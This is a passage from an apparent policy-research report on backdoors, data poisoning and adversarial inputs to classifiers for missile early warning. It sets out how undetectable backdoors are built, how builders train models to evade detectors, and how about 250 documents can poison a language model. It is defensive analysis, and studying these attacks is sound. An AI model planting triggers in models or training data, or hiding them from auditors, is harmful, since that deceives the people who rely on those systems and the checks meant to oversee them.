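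The second experiment used American road signs, with a picture the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The attacker wanted the network to read a stop sign with this picture on it as a speed-limit sign.

| Network | Average accuracy on unmarked signs | Accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Trigger: yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
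| Trigger: picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Trigger: picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A buyer who looked only at the averages would probably have accepted all three backdoored networks. But each was worse than the honestly trained network at recognising speed-limit signs, in one case by 12 percentage points. This difference would have given a buyer reason to investigate if they had an honestly trained network for comparison and checked each type of sign separately.

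Gu and colleagues also found groups of neurons in the road-sign networks that became active only when the trigger was present. Retraining did not remove the backdoor. After they retrained the last layers of a backdoored American network for Swedish signs, it correctly classified about 75 per cent of signs without the trigger and 62 per cent of signs with it. A network retrained in the same way from an American one without the backdoor scored 73 and 70 per cent.

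### A trigger too rare to find by chance

A builder can choose a trigger far more specific than a yellow square. Suppose that only one possible input in 2⁶⁴ carries it, as would happen if 64 binary digits of the input had to match a secret pattern. If testers draw *n* inputs at random, the chance that at least one carries the trigger is

1 − (1 − 2⁻⁶⁴)ⁿ,

which is almost exactly *n*/2⁶⁴ for any number of tests that anyone could run. Since 2⁶⁴ is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, a billion tests would find the trigger with a probability of about 5 in 10¹¹. To have an even chance, the testers would need about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ tests, which would take some 400 years at a billion tests a second.

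By the rule of three, a billion tests without a mistake would support the claim that the classifier gets fewer than 3 random inputs in a billion wrong, which would also be true of the backdoored classifier.

If testers have the classifier's weights, they may be able to work backwards to the trigger instead of finding it by luck, or at least notice that something is odd. Whether a skilled builder can prevent this is partly a question of cryptography.

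### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions of an undetectable backdoor. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish models produced by an honest training procedure from models produced by a dishonest one. A test is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

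The definition has a weaker and a stronger form. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if testers cannot detect it when they can run the model on any inputs they like but cannot look inside it. It is white-box undetectable if they cannot detect it even with full access, including the design, the weights and the training data.

The black-box result covers every kind of classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography assumes this too. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model behaves normally unless its input carries a valid signature, so a tester who found an input on which it differed from the original model would have forged a signature, which the assumption rules out.

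Even testers who have the weights cannot produce an input that triggers the backdoor. But they might notice that the model contains a part that checks signatures, since the construction does not hide it. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a builder can make any neural network immune to the standard method of retraining, so a buyer who retrains the delivered model may leave the backdoor unchanged.

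The white-box results are stronger but cover only Random Fourier Features and simple networks of random ReLU units (a common type of artificial neuron), both of which have a single hidden layer between input and output. Both kinds of network begin with random numbers. The dishonest builder draws these numbers from a source that looks random but has a hidden pattern only the builder knows, and then follows the agreed training procedure faithfully. Anyone who could reliably tell the finished model from an honest one could also tell the patterned numbers from truly random ones. That would require solving problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. For the first kind of network, these are problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and for the second, the problem is finding a hidden cluster in a random graph.

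An audit of the builder's records might therefore find nothing wrong, because the training data and code could match the contract exactly and only the random numbers would have been tampered with. The buyer could respond by supplying the random numbers, or by having several independent servers generate them together. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this protects a buyer who is only renting computing power much better than one who also depends on the supplier to design the model. A military customer would usually depend on the supplier for both.

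The white-box result also limits certified robustness, the guarantee against altered inputs. Suppose a training method always produced robust models and an efficient program could certify them. If a builder could put an undetectable backdoor into that method's models, the program would have to certify the backdoored models too, because refusing to certify them would reveal the backdoor. A certificate would therefore not show that a model was robust.

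The Random Fourier Features result has a serious weakness, however. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the secret can efficiently produce misleading inputs at least as effective as the builder's, so the backdoor gives the builder no power that outsiders lack. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes working code for this backdoor, so it is no longer only theoretical, but the code covers the same narrow type of model.

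### The 2026 result for deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues improve on the 2022 work in two ways. Their backdoors are statistically undetectable, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely do better than guess whether a model has one. They also prove, assuming that lattice problems are hard, that nobody without the secret can efficiently match what the builder can do.

The result applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

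- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed table of random numbers, which training never changes, and so compresses *n* input values into a smaller number, *m*.
- In the remaining layers, a small change going in cannot produce a very large change coming out, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital image.

The statistical distance between clean and backdoored models is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compressed its input a hundredfold, this bound would be 0.1. A tester given a model that was equally likely to be clean or backdoored would then identify which it was at most 55 per cent of the time.

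The three theorems compare as follows:

| Result | Models covered | What the testers may use | What the proof of undetectability assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, 2022 | Any classifier | Any inputs they choose, with efficient computation | One-way functions exist |
| White-box, 2022 | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | All the weights and training data, with efficient computation | Lattice problems, or finding hidden clusters, are infeasible |
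| Statistical, 2026 | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | All the weights, with unlimited computation | Nothing |

The 2026 backdoor makes two very different inputs look almost identical to the network, whereas the others make a tiny change flip the label. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use such pairs to create false negatives or false positives. To hide a missile this way, the attacker would need a secret change that also turned something harmless into a real missile track. Because the secret is a random pattern, it is hard to see how that would work for infrared tracks. A classifier that uses a few dozen measurements of each track would also have little to compress, although one that worked on raw images might meet the first condition.

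Other researchers have tried to cover more realistic networks. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, one extension from 2024 relies on program obfuscation that is far too heavy to be practical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the argument to image classifiers that are already trained, but its "clean" comparison is a benign model with random noise added to the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also deals with modern networks. All these results assume a builder who controls the weights or the random numbers. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that someone who can influence a model only through its training labels cannot hide a trigger rule in this cryptographic sense.

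### Possible is not the same as likely

None of these theorems gives the probability that a particular supplier has planted a backdoor. That probability depends on whether someone on the project has the motive, skill and access to do it, and on whether the classifier's design would allow it.

The best public evidence on how common backdoors are comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, ran to find hidden triggers in AI models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that nobody is seeing hidden triggers in real use. They also tried the programme's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is reassuring about crude backdoors, but the detectors would have missed any undetectable ones, and results from public repositories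 may not apply to models built by a military contractor.

Sabotage by insiders is less hypothetical. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged a model's training by altering code. Details are sparse and the case apparently involved no hidden trigger, but it suggests that even a junior employee can have enough access to sabotage a model.

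### What detectors have achieved

TrojAI tested detectors in a long series of rounds. In each, NIST and its partners trained clean and backdoored models, released some to the competing teams and kept the rest secret for testing. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

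Two methods did best. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights, usually after training on examples of clean and backdoored models. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that reliably pushes the model towards one answer. These are some of the best results that three leading teams reached with trigger inversion:

| What the models did | Round | Best AUC |
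|---|---|---|
| Classified images | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Found objects in images | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Classified images | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Identified malicious Android apps | November 2023 | 0.99 |
| Identified hostile network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Generated text | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The models most like a launch classifier were probably the small networks that used 135 measurements of each PDF file to label it harmless or malicious. One team's detector, which examined how much each measurement influenced the answer, reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on them. But the network-traffic models were also small and had two labels, and the best trigger-inversion result on those was only 0.71. It would be unwise to assume either figure for a warning system without testing it.

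More recent detectors have done well on image classifiers. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) reports one that identified 87 of 88 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3 of 88 clean ones, although the two kinds of backdoor used were designed to be hard to detect. In other tests in the paper, a rival detector caught at least 96 per cent of the backdoored models with some network designs and none with others.

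Reese and colleagues found that backdoor detectors built for one round often did badly on models from another, although some teams' later detectors worked better across rounds. Backdoors are also harder to notice in large networks that do simple jobs, because these networks have spare capacity, so a buyer should ask for the smallest launch classifier that does the job well. Clean models also cause false alarms, because they can learn shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger.

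Detection also depends on how much of the training data the builder plants the trigger in. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a method that spots triggered images by comparing the images in a batch with one another. On a score that rewards stopping triggered images without losing accuracy on ordinary ones, the method averaged 0.97 when 5 per cent of the training data carried the trigger, but 0.70 when 0.1 per cent did. A version that judged images as they arrived, as a warning system would need to, reached only 0.63 at the lower rate.

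Backdoors that work only some of the time can be even harder to find. In TrojAI's text-generation round, four detectors had perfect scores on models whose triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models with weaker triggers, the worst of the four did little better than chance. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker triggers typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05.

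Weak backdoors are less useful for hiding a large attack, because detecting even a few missiles is enough to raise the alarm. If a trigger works 95 per cent of the time and its failures are independent, the chance that it hides all of 100 missiles is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If it works 99 per cent of the time, the chance is still only about 37 per cent. An attacker who wanted to hide a single missile, or to make the count unreliable, could use a much less reliable trigger.

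### When the builder knows the test

A builder may know which detector the buyer will use and train the model to evade it. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) tested two such strategies, with 240 backdoored models for each. Both evaded the detector to some extent. The more disruptive one also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy and made the trigger less reliable, and the detector still caught some of the models.

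*SpecGuard* (2026) found a sharper trade-off with a detector that checks each query while a model is running. When the attacker tried only mildly to avoid detection, the backdoor still worked fully, but the detector's AUC was 0.92. When the attacker tried hard enough to reduce detection almost to chance, the trigger's success rate fell to 23 per cent, then 6 per cent and finally zero. This is good evidence that hiding a backdoor can make it less effective, but it concerns one detector, and the theorems show that for some designs a builder can make a backdoor both hidden and effective.

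A buyer can also make it harder for a contractor to prepare for the test. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) considers an authority that checks a provider's models against pools of clean and poisoned models, without knowing what trigger the provider might have used. A nuclear organisation would have to build such pools itself, since nobody has a collection of sabotaged launch classifiers. It could keep the pools and the choice of detectors secret from the contractor.

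### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Users may be able to stop a backdoor from working even if nobody can tell whether the model has one. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the user add random noise to each input several times and average the model's answers. If the trigger is a change much smaller than the noise, it has little effect on the average. The method doesn't require trusting the model, but the proof that it keeps the model accurate relies on some assumptions about the real world. Adding more noise also causes more ordinary errors, and a builder who knows how much noise the user will add can choose a larger trigger.

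A later approach starts from regularities in the correct answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that users can sometimes reduce or remove a backdoor without detecting it or looking inside the model. They drew on an idea called random self-reducibility, in which the answer for one input follows from the answers for other, randomly chosen inputs. The textbook case is a linear function, for which

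*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*).

A user who wants *f*(*x*) can pick *r* at random, ask the model only about *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each question looks random on its own, so a trigger hidden in *x* never reaches the model intact. This works only if the true answers follow a rule like *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*), and nobody has shown that they do when the task is telling a missile from a fire.

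TrojAI also ran rounds on repairing models. One team's method corrected the internal signals of road-sign classifiers as they ran. The triggers then worked only 7 per cent of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 96 per cent or more. The team had trained the method on 288 networks, half of which had backdoors with similar patch triggers, so it might do worse against an unfamiliar kind of trigger. Reese and colleagues regard completely removing a backdoor as an unsolved problem, because nobody can be sure that a repaired model is clean.

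For early warning, an incomplete repair could still be very valuable. If a trigger that once hid every missile now worked 7 per cent of the time, the classifier would detect about 93 of every 100 missiles. The attacker would also find it hard to know in advance whether the repair had worked.

### Getting the trigger through a sensor

The theorems assume that the attacker can set the input's digits exactly, but someone attacking a warning satellite usually cannot. The trigger has to start as something physical and still work after being altered by distance, the atmosphere, the detector's noise and the software that turns images into tracks.

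If noise has a 1 per cent chance of flipping each digit of the 64-digit pattern independently, the whole pattern arrives intact about 53 per cent of the time. If the chance is 5 per cent, this falls to under 4 per cent. If the noise scrambles the digits completely, an attacker can produce the trigger only by chance. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a builder can make a trigger tolerate some noise, but only if the trigger changes the input by much more than the noise does.

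Physical triggers can work, however. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and their network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. Reese and colleagues also thought that an attacker would often be unable to alter the signal between a sensor and a model, so they tried triggers that could occur in the scene itself. In one simulation, a robot with a laser scanner behaved normally until it sensed nearby objects moving around it in a particular formation. Neither a close-range photograph nor a simulated laser scan is much like an infrared satellite's view of a missile plume.

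A trigger that can survive a sensor has to be fairly coarse, which also helps the testers, because there are far fewer coarse patterns than exact ones. Suppose every workable trigger combined ten physical features of a launch, each with ten distinguishable settings. There would be 10 billion combinations, and if each took a tenth of a second to simulate, 1,000 computers could run them all in about 12 days. Every simulated track would be a missile, so the testers would need to explain any combination that the classifier consistently rejected.

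The search would fail if the testers left out the feature the builder had chosen, or if their simulated plumes were unrealistic. An accomplice inside the ground system could also bypass the sensor by altering the data after it arrived, and could then use an exact digital trigger.

### What a clean record establishes

A clean test record shows that a supplier's model makes few mistakes on inputs like those tested. If the testers also scan the weights and find nothing, the model is less likely to have a backdoor of a kind the scanner can find, though how much less likely depends on the builder's skill.

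This example keeps the earlier assumption of a 1 in 100 chance that somebody has sabotaged the classifier. It also assumes a scanner as good as the one that caught 87 of 88 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3 of 88 clean ones, and that this scanner flags models with undetectable backdoors only as often as clean ones.

| Share of saboteurs who can make an undetectable backdoor | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
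|---|---|
| None | about 1 in 8,400 |
| Half | about 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

If all saboteurs are crude, a clean scan is excellent evidence that a model has no backdoor. If half of them are skilled, a clean scan only halves the risk, and a better scanner would hardly reduce it further. A flagged model would have only about a 23 per cent chance of containing a backdoor, even if no saboteurs were skilled, because honest suppliers far outnumber saboteurs.

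Tests can therefore lower the upper bound on robust risk for triggers that testers can describe and search for, which may include many that could pass through a real sensor. For other triggers, the bound stays at 1 unless the official has evidence from outside the model. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded in 2022 that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted builder has to assume the risk of a backdoor.

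The buyer can rely less on the builder by choosing the network design, supplying the random numbers and repeating the training on its own computers. It would still rely on whoever supplied the training data.

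## Whether outsiders can corrupt the training data or the inputs

Even if a buyer trains the classifier on its own computers with engineers it trusts, outsiders may tamper with the training data before it arrives or alter what the sensors detect once the classifier is in service.

### Broad and narrow poisoning

Data poisoning can lower a model's accuracy overall or cause errors only on certain inputs. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, call the first kind indiscriminate. A targeted attack preserves accuracy except on a particular input the attacker chose, and a backdoor attack preserves it except on inputs that carry a trigger. A buyer's acceptance test would catch most indiscriminate attacks because it measures accuracy, but a model with a targeted or backdoor attack can pass.

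*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) gave an early demonstration of the broad kind of poisoning. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest gap it can find. Biggio and colleagues trained one on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. Adding a single altered and mislabelled image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. However, the attacker in the experiment knew the whole training set, which they admitted was generally unrealistic, and a warning agency would notice that many errors.

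Gu and colleagues showed that backdoors in neural networks are much less conspicuous. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports the same for several simpler classifiers. Swapping labels visibly lowered their accuracy. Backdoors worked at least 96.7 per cent of the time and never lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by more than 3.3 percentage points, even with a fifth of the training data poisoned.

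### How few documents can poison a language model

Researchers used to assume that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, to the training text.

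Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it when their training text included 250 of these documents, but not when it included 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's, so more than 20 times as much clean data did not prevent the attack. When the team fine-tuned existing models, training them further on a smaller dataset, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

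Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and did not check whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers usually add. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Retraining would help a warning agency less if the poisoned tracks stayed in its archive, because each new model would learn from them.

It is unclear whether the result applies to sensor classifiers. It might, because a trigger is a pattern that nothing in the clean data contradicts, so adding more clean data does not train the model to ignore it. This reasoning doesn't depend on language. Engineers also usually train small classifiers on the same archive many times, so each poisoned track would influence the weights repeatedly. However, a launch classifier may have thousands of weights rather than billions, and so less spare capacity for learning an exception.

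The closest evidence comes from models that process images, and it is mixed:

- *CIS-BA* (2025) describes a backdoor in an object detector, triggered by a person holding an umbrella overhead. Its success rate rose with the share of poisoned images and levelled off above 0.9 per cent.
- *BackdoorVLM* (2025) reports that image triggers which did poorly when 1 per cent of the data was poisoned all worked well at about 5 per cent.
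- In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), backdoors failed completely at 0.1 per cent.

If a dataset stays the same size, the number of poisoned examples rises along with their share. The experiments therefore cannot show which of the two matters, so these figures don't confirm the old assumption that the share does.

For a warning archive, the distinction may matter little in practice. Suppose the archive holds 3,000 real launches and, at Reim's ratio of 1,200 to one, 3.6 million false tracks. If 250 poisoned examples were enough here too, an attacker would have to relabel about 8 per cent of the launches as false, but only 0.007 per cent of the tracks. An inspector who rechecked 10,000 randomly chosen false tracks would have only an even chance of finding any of the 250. The inspector would find them far more easily by comparing the archive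 with announced space launches and radar records of missile tests.

### A closed archive with few examples

The 2025 result is less alarming for early warning than for a chatbot because outsiders cannot easily reach a classified archive. But the archive is small, so anyone who does reach it has more influence over the classifier. If the satellites have recorded 20 flights of a new missile, mislabelling ten would corrupt half of the classifier's examples of it.

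If the training data is simulated, an attacker could affect every artificial missile with a single change to the simulator, instead of inserting 250 examples one by one.

Pretrained components again expose a classifier to data from the open internet. To reduce the amount of data they need, engineers can start with a model that somebody else trained on public images and fine-tune it on their own. Cinà and colleagues describe a kind of targeted attack that depends on this practice. The poisoned examples exploit the way the pretrained part represents images, and the attack fails if the engineers retrain that part. But engineers who chose a pretrained model because they had few examples of launches may not have enough data to retrain it.

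A rival state also adds to the archive each time it tests a missile. Biggio and colleagues point out that attackers who cannot reach a database may still be able to supply it with new examples, as malware writers do when security firms collect their programs. A rival can't label its launches in someone else's archive, but it can decide which missiles to test in view of the satellites. As a result, the archive may have the least data on the launches that are most important to recognize.

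Hershkovitz warns that screening often misses poisoned examples designed to look valid, and advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will occur. No published case or experiment concerns early-warning data. The nearest official study, *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data* (Eggers and Sample, 2020), deals with protecting nuclear sites and materials, for example by detecting intruders. Eggers and Sample note that developers assume their training data include everything a model will need to interpret. An archive of early-warning data cannot meet that assumption because it contains no large nuclear attack.

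Ordinary security helps with all of these routes. Cinà and colleagues recommend letting only authorised, trusted people change or validate training data, logging who changed what, and collecting data at varied times and places so that no single source can corrupt it all. The first measure requires the agency to vet people, even though the attacker is an outsider.

### Why small changes can change the answer

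An adversarial input leaves the training data alone and exploits the finished model. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*.

It calls the track a launch if the score is above zero. The inputs with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary.

Suppose the input is an image of 10,000 pixels, every weight is either 1 or −1, and each pixel changes by 0.01. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 1. If an attacker matches the direction of each change to the sign of that pixel's weight, the changes add up and the score moves by 100. The two altered images would look equally close to the original, but only the attacker's is likely to cross the boundary.

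With *n* inputs, the coordinated change in this example is √*n* times as powerful as the random one, which is 100 times for 10,000 pixels but only six times for a classifier that uses 36 measurements of each track. Neural networks are not linear, but they often behave almost linearly over short distances, so the same reasoning explains much of their weakness to coordinated changes. It also means that passing tests with random sensor noise is little evidence that a classifier can withstand an attack. A buyer who wants to limit the danger has another reason to prefer a small classifier with few inputs.

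### Experiments in the physical world

Like a backdoor's trigger, an adversarial change to a missile would have to be physical and still be detectable when the signal reaches the sensor. Researchers have studied such changes on vehicles and people, mostly at short range.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested printed patterns, known as patches, on a property in the Californian desert. A drone filmed a Jeep driving with and without patches in the scene. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) filmed patches on and around three cars from a tall building and a drone. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed roof decals within the limits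 of a real printer, then tested them in simulation and in print.

*Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses cold patches on pedestrians to hide them from a thermal camera. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulates reflectors on and near a vehicle to make a classifier misread its radar image.

| Target and sensor | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jeep, drone camera (2022) | Printed patches, mostly from about 120 m | Attack ineffective |
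| Cars, overhead camera (2026) | Printed patches, about 40 m and 60 m; attacker knew the model fully | Detector's confidence fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of normal |
| Vehicles, simulated overhead camera (2026) | Decals seen from almost directly above | 69 per cent success at 19–30 m, 4 per cent at 50–63 m |
| Pedestrians, thermal camera (2026) | Cold patches at 4.8–8.4 m | 93 per cent success overall, falling from 100 to 85 per cent with distance |
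| Vehicle, simulated radar (2025) | Four reflectors; attacker knew the model fully | 69 per cent success |

The thermal result shows that physical attacks on infrared recognition can work very well. The attackers needed only the model's confidence scores, not access to its inner workings. But the test covered one detector at distances under nine metres. In digital tests on one dataset, the same kind of patch hid 90 per cent of pedestrians from one detector but only 20 per cent from another with a different design.

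The overhead results are much weaker. Shrestha and colleagues found no effect from their printed decals, though their test was too small to rule out a success rate of up to 13.3 per cent. Hartnett and colleagues concluded that the real-world threat may be overstated, but they had not tried many settings and judged some results by eye. Attackers may also choose the wrong design if they rely on simulation. Woo and Lee got their best digital result from strips around the car, but a patch on the roof worked better on real cars.

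An attack's success rate also needs to be compared with that of an ordinary object of the same size. When Shrestha and colleagues tested programs that draw a box around each vehicle, an unoptimised decal accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success, which suggests that the attack worked mostly by covering part of the roof.

Another of their tests shows why digital results can be misleading. Every attack worked when they fitted a separate digital patch to each of 24 images, but a single printable patch for all vehicles worked on 42 per cent of the same images. Someone planning a missile attack would face the harder version of this problem, because they could not know in advance exactly what each satellite would record.

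There is even less evidence for radar. Lemeire and colleagues found no published attack of this kind that anyone had validated against a flying imaging radar. They also note that labelled radar images are scarce and often secret, which makes it harder for an attacker to build a copy of the target model to practise on.

A missile designed to fool the classifier looks difficult to build, though nobody has published an experiment that would settle the matter. Some American warning satellites watch from about 36,000 kilometres away, so a missile's plume probably covers very few pixels. Any fine pattern would blur away, leaving broad features such as brightness, timing and movement. Designers cannot change these features freely because the missile still has to fly properly. Testing against the real system would also be difficult, because the attacker would not see the classifier's output and each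 test flight would give the defenders another recording.

### Decoys and jamming

Militaries deceived sensors long before machine learning. In 1943, British bombers dropped strips of foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. Hartnett and colleagues point out that cheap ways to hide and imitate objects already exist, so an adversarial pattern is only interesting if it works better than those.

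A decoy, the older kind of deception, imitates the real thing closely enough to mislead any observer that relies on the same signal, including a person or a hand-written program. The newer kind, an adversarial pattern, exploits the decision boundary a particular model has learned, and a person may see nothing in it. *MirrorGuard* (2026) gives an example from laser scanners. Researchers can design objects to fool a learned detector, and defenders can respond by strengthening that detector. But a mirror creates a false object in the raw measurements, so it fools every program that uses them, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector.

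Attacks on the raw signal have worked better outside the laboratory than many adversarial patterns. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes real-world tests in which researchers made car radars report nonexistent objects or miss real ones, although researchers had shown some other methods only under controlled conditions. Attackers may also combine signal attacks with adversarial patterns. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) designed an attack that a jammer could in principle carry out against a learned radar detector, but they did not report a field test.

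Machine learning can also help the defence. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) cites work on neural networks that recognise deceptive jamming. Replacing a hand-written classifier with a learned one adds a new weakness but does not necessarily make the whole system easier to fool. An official needs to know both whether somebody can construct an adversarial input for the learned classifier and whether it performs worse than the old software against decoys and jamming.

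### A guarantee against small changes

The defender's strongest reply is certified robustness. Many defences that seemed to work later failed against better attacks, so some researchers looked for proofs that would cover all small changes to an input, instead of trying to block known attacks. Randomised smoothing is the best-known way to do this for large models. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection it gives.

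Like Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 proposal for neutralising backdoors, the method runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the input. It then returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ the share of noisy copies that receive the most common label and *p*₂ the share that receive the runner-up. The answer cannot change if the attacker moves the input by less than

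*R* = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)].

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With only two labels, launch and false track, the formula simplifies to

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*₁).

Suppose the pixels range from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the classifier calls 99 per cent of the noisy copies a launch. Then *R* is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. An attacker could change 100 pixels by 0.11 each, for a total distance of 1.1, and the answer would still be "launch".

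The proof works by finding the worst possible classifier. Of all classifiers that call 99 per cent of the noisy copies a launch, the one that an attacker can fool most easily has a straight boundary directly across the attacker's path. If the attacker moves the input by a distance *d*, the share of launch votes under that classifier falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − *d*/σ),

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. For *d* = 1, the share is still about 63 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent only at *d* = 1.16, and any other classifier would do at least as well. The guarantee therefore covers every possible attack within that distance, including ones that nobody has invented.

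### What the guarantee costs

Noise makes ordinary classification harder. Cohen and colleagues tested smoothing on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly, with a guarantee that no change to the image within the stated radius would alter the classification.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same model |
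|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A launch classifier has an easier task, with two labels instead of 1,000, so its figures could be much better. But it would still face a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several results that suggest this trade-off is inherent in smoothed models.

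Smoothing also takes a lot of computing, because engineers can only estimate *p*₁ by running the model repeatedly. Even if the model classified all 10,000 noisy copies as launches, they could claim with 99.9 per cent confidence only that *p*₁ was above 0.9993, which limits *R* to 3.2σ. Using 100,000 copies would raise the limit only to 3.8σ. If each run took a tenth of a second, 10,000 runs would take 17 minutes on one computer, more than half the time American leaders might have before the first detonations. A thousand computers could finish in one second. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also reports a method that is nearly ten times faster.

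The result is still a statistical estimate. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the usual chance of wrongly certifying an input at under 0.1 per cent and describes even that as too high for security-critical uses. That standard seems too strict for early warning, because the classifier's ordinary miss rate may well be higher than 0.1 per cent and other sensors can also detect missiles.

Certificates can also understate a model's robustness. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a smoothed classifier resisted test attacks up to 30 percentage points more often than its certificates guaranteed, although the two figures used different baselines. The attacks were developed against a different model, so better ones might have narrowed the gap. The classifier's true robustness probably lies between the test results and the certified bound.

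The more serious limitation is that smoothing guarantees cover only certain kinds of small change. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes them as covering additive changes, meaning numbers added to the input. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers have extended the method to other measures of distance and to some geometric changes, such as rotation. But a missile with a different engine or a flatter path may differ too much from every track in the archive for a certificate on the old tracks to cover it. If the classifier wrongly rejects the new missile, smoothing might certify only that it will keep rejecting similar ones.

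For a simple launch classifier, engineers may not need smoothing. Cohen and colleagues note that a linear classifier's distance from its boundary is easy to calculate exactly, and that smoothing leaves such a classifier unchanged. An agency could use a linear model on a few dozen measurements and calculate the smallest change in those measurements that would make the model reject each recorded launch. It would then have to decide whether the simpler model missed too many launches.

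### A guarantee against poisoned examples

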